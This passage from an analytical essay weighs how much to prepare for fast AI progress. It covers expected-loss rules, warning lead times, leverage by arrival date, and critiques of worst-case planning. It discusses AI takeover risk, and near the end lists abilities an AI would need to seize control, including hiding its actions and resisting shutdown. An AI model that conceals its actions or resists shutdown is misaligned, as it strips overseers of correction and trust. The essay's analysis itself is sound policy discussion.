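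The rule is therefore more useful for testing a particular precaution than for setting a budget. A planner who doubts the inputs can work out how low $p$ must be for the precaution to fail the test, then check whether any credible people put it that low. With $L$ at 100 and $c$ at 2, the threshold is 6.7%. If $L$ were only 40, the threshold would be 16.7%, and Ord's 1 in 5 would only just exceed it.

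### Waiting for a warning

Preparing now may be better than never preparing but worse than waiting for a warning. Jewson and colleagues describe an organiser who can cancel a Saturday event cheaply on Thursday, or pay more to cancel on Friday with a better forecast. They also consider a council that could build a sea wall now, or go without one for some years and then build it when it has a better idea of how high the sea will rise.

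For AI, let $w$ be the chance that a usable warning comes first if fast progress is on its way. A warning is usable if it leaves enough time to put the precaution in place. A planner who waits will pay $c$ and prevent a loss of $rL$ only if fast progress comes with a warning, which has a probability of $pw$. Ignoring false alarms, the average net gain from waiting is $pw(rL - c)$. The average net gain from acting now is $prL - c$. Acting now is better if

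$$p(1-w)\,r\,L > c\,(1-pw).$$

The left side is the loss that waiting would fail to prevent because no warning came, and the right side is the money that waiting would save on average.

| Chance of a usable warning | Extra loss from waiting | Average saving from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1.8 | Act now |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.68 | Wait |

With these figures, the two choices are equally good when the chance of a usable warning is about 71%. Someone who accepts a 20% chance of fast progress can therefore still have a sound reason not to prepare yet, but only if they believe a usable warning is likely.

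False alarms reduce the advantage of waiting. To calculate the cost of relying on warnings, CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, assigns a cost of $C$ to every alarm, correct or false, and $L$ to every miss. If $w$ is 80%, acting now becomes the better choice again when false alarms prompt the planner to prepare in more than 30% of the cases where progress turns out to be slower. David Stephenson of the University of Exeter has made similar calculations for repeated weather warnings, using how often the event happens, the ratio of cost to loss, and the share of events that the warnings predict.

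A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning. In 1999, volcanologists at Tungurahua in Ecuador issued an early alert that led to a temporary evacuation, accepting some loss of credibility. Ord has a similar worry about AI. If people name a single year and it passes uneventfully, others may conclude that the whole concern was mistaken.

Jewson and colleagues tested their rule for whether to decide now or wait on real temperature forecasts. Overall, it led to better decisions than three simpler strategies, though the best of those beat it with some settings. They could run this test because forecasters have long records of how much predictions change from one day to the next. No such record exists for warnings of fast AI progress, so any value of $w$ is a judgement.

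The estimate of $w$ should be specific to the fast case. In the *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* interview, Ord points out that people learned to manage cars and guns from the harm that weaker versions did. If AI made five years of progress in one year, it could skip the intermediate failures that would otherwise prompt governments to act. Many warnings during years of steady progress would therefore be poor evidence that $w$ is high.

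### Lead time and losses that nobody can undo

A warning may come early enough for one precaution but too late for a slower one. Suppose that, if fast progress is coming, a clear sign is equally likely to appear at any time in the two years before it. If work starts when the sign appears, a precaution that takes six months has a 75% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes a year has a 50% chance. With the costs and losses above, a planner could wait for the sign before starting anything that takes less than about seven months, but should start anything slower now.

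Ord makes this point by giving the town a second kind of defence. Earthworks could divert the lava, but the town will not have time to build them if the volcano erupts within a year, so it also needs an evacuation plan. If it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. Mosca's inequality for encryption likewise compares the time a migration takes with the time available.

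Lead time also affects which $p$ to use, because a precaution can't help if it isn't ready when AI arrives. Ord's 80% range implies a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. If he puts the chance within five years at 20%, a measure that takes three years can help in only half of those cases. The relevant $p$ is then 10%, and the average loss prevented falls from 6 to 3, which is still more than the cost of 2. A measure that took five years would help in none of those cases, so it would be worth taking only if it helped enough when AI arrived later.

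Some losses, such as the theft of an AI company's most capable model, begin before any warning arrives. Suppose the chance of a warning is 80%, but a fifth of the loss that preparation could have prevented has already happened by the time it comes. The average gain from waiting then falls from 4.48 to 3.52. Acting now gains 4, so it becomes the better choice even though a warning is very likely.

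Precautions can also be irreversible, which is a reason to wait. A council that builds its sea wall too low may have to pay for a second one. Jewson and colleagues note that the council might be able to start now with a wall that engineers can raise later, though this would probably cost more. Similarly, a government could pass emergency AI powers that take effect only under stated conditions, or train inspectors before deciding what they should inspect. Such measures may prevent less of the loss than finished ones would, but they shorten the time needed to put later measures in place.

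### What worst-case planning leaves out

This reasoning is easy to confuse with worst-case planning, because both can lead a government to prepare for something it doesn't expect. A worst-case planner compares only the losses under fast progress, 100 without preparation and 72 with it, and so would prepare whether the chance of fast progress was 20%, 1% or one in a million.

At 1%, the expected-loss rule gives the opposite answer. Preparation would cost 2 and prevent an average loss of 0.3, so the money would be better spent elsewhere. When the chance is 20%, the expected-loss rule would pay up to 6 for preparation, while a worst-case planner would pay up to 30, the full amount by which preparation reduces the loss from fast progress. A worst-case planner would also never wait for a warning, however likely, because in the worst case none comes.

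Ord's mayor has to act because the chance of an eruption is 20%. If the experts had said one in a million, the mayor could reasonably have carried on as usual, even though the lava would do just as much damage.

### The share nobody has measured

The least certain quantity in the rule is $r$, the share of the loss that preparation removes. Marzocchi and Woo could use simulations of hot gas and ash flowing down Vesuvius to estimate how many people an evacuation would save. Nobody has measured $r$ for any precaution against fast AI progress, and no evidence supports the 0.3 in the example.

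Jones also has to assume how much spending would reduce the risk. The model's main version has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's economic output would eliminate a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero, even with the same 1% risk.

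Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and several other quantities at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but in 33% of the simulations it was zero. Gilson explains that in those cases either the risk was negligible or the efforts to reduce it didn't work. The average supports spending a lot only if the ranges are about right, and Jones had no record of past spending on which to base the ranges for effectiveness.

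In the simpler example, with $p$ at 0.2, $L$ at 100 and $c$ at 2, preparation has to remove at least 10% of the loss to be worth its cost. A plan that officials write but never rehearse might remove almost none. Ord's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, complains that although some people in government already accept that AI could arrive early, this has almost no effect on what their institutions do.

Some measures could have a negative $r$, meaning that they would make the loss from fast progress worse. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence but accepts that it could backfire. It might provoke a backlash, or let companies accumulate computing power and advance to just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ended. If a measure that cost 2 made the loss from fast progress 5% worse, the expected loss, including that cost, would rise from 20 to 23.

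Preparation might also make fast progress more likely. Some critics say AI companies speed up progress by building the most capable models themselves, which the companies justify by saying that progress might be fast and somebody careful should be in the lead. With the original figures, preparation that raised the chance of fast progress from 20% to 26% would do slightly more harm than good, even if it still removed 30% of the loss.

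Some precautions may still be useful. A planner who is unsure about $r$ can use its average, just as for an uncertain $p$. Suppose a measure is equally likely to remove 30% of the loss or to add 10% to it. On average it removes 10%, which exactly covers its cost of 2, so it is no better than doing nothing. But if a trial could show which was true before the planner had to pay for the measure, the planner could adopt it only if it worked. The trial would be worth up to 2, but it would add to the measure's lead time.

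## How much effort should go to the earliest dates

Toby Ord wants governments to hedge by planning somewhat more for early dates. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord's essay that most people should focus on the early dates. Both accept hedging but disagree about how much to do, which depends partly on how much more good the same effort does if AI arrives soon.

### Probability times leverage

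Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. A timeline's weight is its probability multiplied by its leverage. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, and that effort has three times as much leverage in that case as in the later one. The early case has a weight of $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ and the later case has a weight of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. The early case therefore has 43% of the total weight, more than twice its probability.

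If every unit of effort did as much good as the one before, the best plan would put everything into the later case, because its probability times its leverage is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the early case. These figures therefore don't imply that 43% of the effort should go to the early case. At a probability of 20%, the early case has the higher product only if its leverage is more than four times as great. At three times the leverage, it needs a probability above 25%.

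Returns usually diminish, so the best place for the next unit of work changes as work accumulates. Suppose each doubling of the work on a case adds the same amount to the chance of success. By the time AI arrives, the early case will have received 100 units of work and the later case 300, so leverage is three times as great in the early case. A funder has another 100 units to give. Under these assumptions, the best plan makes the total work on each case proportional to its probability. The early case has a 20% probability, so it should have 100 of the 500 total units. It will receive that many without the funder, so all the new work should go to the later case. If the early case were going to receive only 50 units without the funder, it would have six times the leverage and 60% of the weight, and it should get 40 of the new 100.

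### Reasons to concentrate on early dates

If AI surpasses human experts in two years, few people beyond those already working on its dangers will have had time to help. If it takes fifteen years, governments and many new researchers will probably have joined them. Greenblatt also thinks it is easier to aim work at an early date, because less will have changed by then. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney expects people to predict more accurately how AI will be built if it comes soon. Planners can name the companies and politicians likely to matter in 2028, but not in 2045.

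Greenblatt adds that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that effort usually does more good in more dangerous situations. This holds only up to a point, because on Yudkowsky's logistic curve effort makes the most difference when the chance of success is near 50%. If that chance is 50% for an early arrival and 90% for a later one, the same proportional improvement in the odds raises the chance of success about 2.8 times as much in the early case. If the chances are 5% and 60%, it raises the chance only a fifth as much in the early case as in the later one. A pessimist may therefore do better to work on later dates, which Delaney calls "playing to your outs".

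The argument from timing is stronger because it doesn't depend on how dangerous either case is. If people prepare for 2028 and it passes quietly, they can still turn to 2040, but they can't go back to 2028 if they started with 2040. Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful later, and thinks work aimed at later dates transfers less well. Delaney points out an exception for work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement or negotiating some kinds of treaty, because fifteen years of it can't be rushed through at the end.

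Greenblatt's conclusion depends on probability as well as leverage. In the reply to Ord, Greenblatt put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If the early case has a 50% probability, any leverage advantage gives it more than half the weight, and a threefold advantage gives it 75%.

### A leverage-weighted calendar

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, a post in the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaces the date on which AI reaches some level with the dates on which people will make the most important decisions about it. Some of those decisions come before the milestone and some come after. In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed a rough division of their importance, which tlevin then multiplied by an assumed leverage for each period.

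| Period | Share of importance | Assumed leverage | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Accounting for leverage gives the most weight to the period that would otherwise be least important. But tlevin adapted the multipliers from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be "totally wrong". Changing the leverage before 2029 from 3 to 1.5 would lower that period's share to 28%, while changing it to 6 would raise the share to 61%.

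Some choices don't need such precise figures. The post's example is someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan around a median date at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

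The shares of importance favour the degree slightly. Someone who starts work at once is there for all three periods up to 2036, worth 60 points. Someone who studies first misses the 15 points before 2029 but does 1.4 times as much with the remaining 45, which makes 63. After the adjustment for leverage, starting work is worth about 87 and studying first about 61. The leverage before 2029 has to be only a little above 1.2 for starting work to win, so the advice could be right even if the multiplier of 3 is far too high. (tlevin, on leave from a master's degree, probably won't go back.)

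### What success is worth

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor think this case for early dates omits important considerations. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), they compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without considering how likely each date is.

MacAskill and Taylor point out that people who have longer to prepare can gather more money, researchers and knowledge. The forum version of their note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Growth at those rates from 2027 to 2035 would multiply its resources by between two and six. But a larger total also reduces the value of each unit. If every donor's money triples, and each doubling of work adds the same amount to the chance of success,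 each donor's total contribution has about the same effect as before. More time helps most if the extra resources let people do something new. For example, MacAskill and Taylor think slower progress might let funders pay for large numbers of AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers and under reliable control.

Their more original point is that the value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover equals the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. If that future would be 50% better after a 2035 arrival than after a 2027 one, cutting the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

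To compare the futures, each author estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them: that fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything, that the world avoids other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, that enough people with good values gain power, and that those people avoid serious mistakes when they work out what they want and bargain with others. For 2035, MacAskill's figures were 86.5%, 97%, 19.5% and 41.6%, which multiply to 6.8%. On the scale below, the best achievable future is 1.

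| Arrival date | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor rates the future after a 2035 arrival 29% higher than after a 2027 one, and MacAskill rates it 54% higher. They think the main danger of an early arrival is that a handful of people seize power, while a late one is likely to leave China and other authoritarian governments in control of more of the future. MacAskill reportedly rates 2035 58% higher than 2045, and Taylor 93% higher, but Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce the 93% to about 75%.

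MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in these numbers. They call some of them "illegible guesses" and say that 2027 could easily have come out on top if they had made the estimates on a different day. They had first expected the longest timelines to lead to the best futures. They consider the figures less important than the principle that anyone comparing dates should ask what success would be worth at each.

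That principle is sound, but with MacAskill and Taylor's figures it makes only a moderate difference. If the threefold leverage in the earlier example measures only how far effort reduces the risk, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 gives 2.3 or 1.9, and the early case's share of the weight falls from 43% to 37% or 33%. The correction also depends on caring about the long-run future in roughly the way they do. An official whose main concern is preventing deaths or mass unemployment within the next few years could leave it out.

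The case for aiming at later dates is stronger for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as making AI-assisted coups less likely. Their work has lasting value only if AI doesn't take over, and MacAskill and Taylor think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. They can't tell whether such work would achieve more or less at later dates, so they tentatively advise people doing it to aim at around 2045. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument for later dates, but doesn't currently accept it and is very uncertain.

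### A book that might come out too late

Ord once ruled out writing another book because AI might arrive before a project that takes several years is finished. He now thinks that was a mistake. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he estimates a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI by then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

That 80% accounts for the chance of being late but not for leverage. Suppose the alternative to the book is a quick project that does 1 unit of good if AI arrives later and, because of its leverage, 3 units if AI arrives early. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the project does $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$ units of good on average. A book that does nothing if AI arrives early must do more than 1.75 units of good if AI arrives later to beat the project. Without the extra leverage, the book would only have to do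 more than 1.25.

Ord allows for this too, and says that the neglect of AI safety today sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing late. But a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, in which case it easily meets the higher standard. He guesses that an option that would otherwise be someone's best remains so about half the time if it takes five to ten years to produce results. He has also seen slow projects grow. Giving What We Can, which he founded with MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years.

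Some unfinished work may also be useful if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post by Vladimir Nesov, argues that even a very incomplete research programme gives people something to hand over to AIs that are capable of doing research. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. That is a good reason to begin research that nobody could finish by 2028, provided the AIs are trustworthy enough to continue it, but a much weaker reason to begin a book that would be only half-written by then.

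### Assumptions that reverse the answer

The dispute is older than the current forecasts. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He assumed that each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success, and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the other numbers. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that they could direct their work 1.5 times as well towards it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. The value of a unit of work on the early case, relative to the later one, was therefore

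$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 \approx 3.3.$$

This assumes that work done today does not attract more work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the work on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done, so adding 1% now keeps the total 1% higher permanently. The comparison then uses the percentage that a unit of work adds to each total today instead of the tenfold difference in future work. The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work on the later problem, so the ratio becomes $0.22 \times 3$, or 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable.

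Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned weakly towards doing more for early dates. The answer depended heavily on whose estimates he used. Five people's estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much. Putting those two figures into the first model gives ratios of 0.46 and 9.9. So two people who agree about when AI will arrive can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much the world will respond to the danger.

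The best use of additional effort also depends on how much already goes to each date. Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk, unlike governments, hedge strongly against early dates and may even be betting on them. tlevin isn't sure that the field's current division of effort is far from the leverage-weighted one. Ord admits that it is hard to know everything people are working on, and Delaney suggests that somebody try to find out.

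Delaney would aim for the date by which one thinks AI has about a 30% chance of arriving. Under Kokotajlo's spring forecast that date is early 2029, and under Ord's it is probably around 2033. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and thinks people in different positions should aim for different dates even if they agree on every probability. Someone at a leading AI company or in an important government post can act now, and should focus on very early dates. A high-school student should think more about later dates, because they will be able to do far more in fifteen years than in two.

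MacAskill and Taylor divide the work similarly. They want experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on early dates, and funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years. Funders may still do better to spend now than to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder whose spending has diminishing returns. If the funder's median date for AGI was 2030 and making AI safe was hard, the best plan was to spend about 35% of the money each year during this decade. With a median of 2050, it was to spend about 5%. Saving for a late arrival while expecting an early one was only occasionally the best choice. The percentages depend on guessed inputs, and Cook and Corlouer say their model handles research by other people poorly. Cotton-Barratt's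 colleagues disagreed about the amount of that same research.

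## The case against planning around the worst case

Bruce Schneier wrote the essay about mail-order ants that usually introduces people to the security mindset. At a conference he attended, a moderator asked a panel of security leaders for their nightmare scenarios, and they described large attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system. Schneier said that afternoon that his own was people who keep talking about their nightmare scenarios.

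### Acting as if the worst were certain

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, Schneier (2010) objects to people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. They count what could go wrong and leave out the benefits of going ahead. They expect anyone who proposes an action to prove that the worst outcome is impossible. The same reasoning can also support either side of any question. A new nuclear power station might melt down, for example, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Schneier adds that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

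Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, cites the "1% doctrine" attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney. Under this doctrine, a government should respond to a 1% chance that terrorists will get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. The government would then be willing to pay 100 times as much for a precaution as the expected-loss rule justifies.

All of this is compatible with the security mindset. Someone in the habit of looking for ways things can fail will notice that a stranger can have live ants sent to anybody. Deciding whether the company should do anything about it also requires asking how often people would play the trick, how much harm the ants would do and what checking every address would cost. A determined adversary makes the trick more likely, but the company still has to weigh the harm against the cost of checking.

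Schneier also thinks anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it against the status quo. He was defending ordinary life against intrusive security measures. But a company that plans to train a far more capable AI system is also proposing a change, so by this rule AI developers have at least as much to prove as the people who want to restrain them.

### Precautions have risks of their own

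The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that such a rule "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. The principle therefore forbids both, along with everything in between.

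A ban on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, is an example. A terrorist might use one of these models to design a weapon if they remain legal, but a ban might leave hospitals and banks all dependent on a few companies' models, where a single flaw could expose them all at once. A rule against taking any serious risk would therefore forbid both banning the models and allowing them. Switching encryption in a hurry, such as by rushing to SIKE, raises the same difficulty.

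In a shorter version of the argument, *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that the principle can do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Noah Sachs (2011) goes further in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defending the principle partly because it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks they create. This is a sensible demand to make of an AI company if the company can meet it. But if the company had to prove that no catastrophe could ever follow, it could never release anything, and Sunstein's objection would apply again.

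His objection is weaker against a planner who compares worst cases instead of forbidding them all. The maximin rule does this by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If one policy could end in human extinction and another, at worst, in slower medical progress, a planner who follows maximin chooses the second. Sunstein's later paper, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, considers the rule for situations in which people can't assign probabilities, and mentions AI as a possible case. It presents maximin as tempting but warns against it where avoiding the worst case would impose high costs and risks, or give up very large benefits. A planner who follows maximin would give up a near-certain cure for cancer to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, and anyone who finds that unreasonable is already using at least rough probabilities.

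### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Schneier complained that society had lost the ability to calculate probabilities. A reader replied that nobody can calculate them for nearly unique events, and that an invented probability is worse than admitted ignorance. The reader cited the elegant mathematics that banks used to price mortgage investments before the financial crisis.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection to AI forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject basing policy on the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. There is no comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe, so the forecasts are personal judgements,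 and they often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are just as uncertain, and some might make the danger worse. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI to electricity and calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about, but expects the great changes to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was similar. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but its path was already fixed, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade is different because it depends mostly on events that haven't happened yet, so more observation won't resolve it.

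The asteroid is a good argument for research but a weaker one for waiting. Astronomers had seven years and a universally accepted method of measurement, so they could be confident of an answer in time to act. If a few years of study could show whether advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, governments should fund that study before anything expensive. But if people can find out only by building such a system, the answer may come too late to be useful.

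Unreliable probabilities also matter less for precautions that impose little burden, which can be worth taking even on the lowest credible estimate. A more burdensome precaution may be justified on one credible estimate but not on another, and the expected-loss rule can't determine which estimate to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts therefore count most against burdensome precautions.

They also object to some of those measures on political grounds, arguing that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This counts against requiring a licence to build AI models, but hardly against funding defences. It would also be too strong as an absolute rule, since a mayor may have to order an evacuation even when experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt.

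### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Expected-loss reasoning has a further weakness, which Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which a stranger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Suppose the wallet holds 10 coins, and Pascal thinks there is a one in $10^{15}$ chance that the stranger will keep the promise. An offer of $10^{17}$ coins is then worth 100 coins on average, so by this reasoning Pascal should pay. If he decides the chance is only one in $10^{20}$, the stranger can raise the offer to $10^{22}$ coins.

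Balfour's own mugger uses research on threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential. The expected-loss rule is open to the same trick. If a precaution costs 2 and removes 30% of a loss, the rule favors taking it against a one-in-a-trillion danger once the loss exceeds about 6.7 trillion. Someone describing a danger can make the loss almost any size by counting everyone who might ever live. A planner who allowed this would have to pay for protection against whichever danger had the largest claimed loss.

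One of Schneier's readers illustrated the problem with a comet that destroys North America. If a planner considers only probability and damage, the reader wrote, nearly infinite damage makes the comet a top priority however unlikely it is. The reader suggested also considering how well a defence would work and what it would cost. That is enough to dismiss a hopeless or ruinously expensive defence, but a mugger can promise that the defence is cheap and works.

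Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) suggests a better answer, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. For any far-fetched story in which paying the mugger brings a vast reward, there may be an equally far-fetched one in which paying brings a vast loss. Similarly, one person might claim that building superintelligence a day later would lose trillions of future lives, and another that building it a day sooner would. If a planner has no reason to think either story more likely, the two cancel out.

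It also helps to divide a frightening story into steps that experts can examine. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that predictions of extinction have to be falsifiable to count as scientific. Nobody can usefully test such a prediction by waiting for the outcome, but if the claim is that an AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus, a biologist can say which steps would be hard. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, points out that the ingredients, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and says that the attempt would probably fail.

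A 20% chance of fast progress is far greater than one in $10^{15}$. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million. A 20% chance is 200,000 times that, and even a 2% chance is 20,000 times that. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that when its writer asked people who work in AI safety how likely extinction itself was within a decade, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%.

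These figures may be only a "gut feeling", as a person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says. But even if an estimate of 20% is ten times too high, the risk is still 2%. A sceptic who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the people who say 20% are right also arrives at 2% or more. Only someone very confident that those people are wrong can treat the danger as a Pascal's mugging.

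A 2% risk can justify some preparation even if the stakes aren't astronomical. If the loss would be 100 and a precaution removes 30% of it, the precaution prevents an average loss of 0.6, so it is worth taking at a cost of 0.1 but not at a cost of 2.

The precaution must also have a reasonable chance of making a difference. If the disaster had a 20% chance of happening but the remedy had only one chance in $10^{20}$ of working, the proposal would still be a Pascal's mugging. At the same level of danger, a remedy with a 1% chance of working would be an ordinary long shot, since it would avert a real disaster about once in 500 times.

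### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to improve resilience instead of acting on probabilities of catastrophe. Resilience is the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its cause. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning open-weight models. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, and that it would leave everyone relying on a few models and a single line of defence.

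*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to the writer Derek Thompson, develops the argument. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months.

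The history of encryption supports their warning about fear of misuse. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals communicate in secret, and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A planner who considered only criminal use would have missed these benefits.

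Narayanan and Kapoor would rather fund defences that work against many kinds of attack. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, which would hinder terrorists whether or not they used AI. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use AI to find flaws in their own systems. Developers already look for flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long been better than people at finding certain flaws. They have been freely available to attackers too, but defenders have gained from them because defenders have better access to their own systems.

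Many of these proposals are low-regret measures that someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 should also want. They include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, mandatory reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Early warning systems make a usable warning more likely, and officials who already understand the technology can act on it faster.

Other measures help one side at the other's expense. Narayanan and Kapoor like open-weight models because they spread power and let more people build defences, but they admit that such models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to support these models cautiously and be ready to change course. This is hard to do because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction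 ought to be an overriding priority* thinks extinction may be more likely than not, and replies that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is a fair objection to relying on resilience alone, but not to resilience measures that make extinction less likely, such as screening DNA orders.

Resilience takes time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of AI suggests that this could be a serious problem. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly because doing so means changing how they work, but note that attackers don't have to wait for this. If AI advances quickly, attackers may benefit from it years before slower-moving organisations such as hospitals have improved their defences, so work on those defences has to begin before anyone is sure that it will be needed. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor reported in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete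 action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They think restrictions tempt politicians partly because a president can impose them alone, while resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

### Nearer harms and second chances

In 2016, Zack Korman worried about AI wiping out humanity. Now a security engineer whose company uses AI to monitor AI agents, he wrote in 2026 that the focus on extinction "is going to get people killed." He defended his position that year in a debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who expects catastrophe to be much harder to stop than Korman does.

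One argument for focusing on nearer harms is that preparing for fast progress can take resources away from them. Suppose the preparation uses resources worth 2 and prevents an average loss of 6, but takes up security staff who would otherwise have prevented a loss of 5 from ordinary break-ins. It then gives up 7 in total to prevent a loss of 6, so the staff should stay where they are. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that there is no reason to trust a society to deal with future harms from AI if it won't deal with the harms AI already causes.

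In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) also says that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, another security professional, dismisses the arguments as science fiction in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. He suspects a motive behind them, saying they help the leading AI companies recruit.

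Guerrero-Saade may be right about the companies' motives, but many people outside the companies make the same arguments. The claim about diverted effort depends on how much the two kinds of work compete, and they plainly overlap in part. Korman's own product is an example, because a company needs to watch its AI agents whether it fears a data breach or a takeover. Gary Marcus is impatient with doomsday stories, but he responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face by calling for companies to slow down or pause. He wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the incident should be a wake-up call.

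Korman expects failures like this to give people chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop. An earlier essay, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, similarly argued that any path to extinction by a rogue AI would include stages that could serve as warnings. Axios lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could take control, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test for these abilities, though a system that is good at hiding its actions may also hide that ability.

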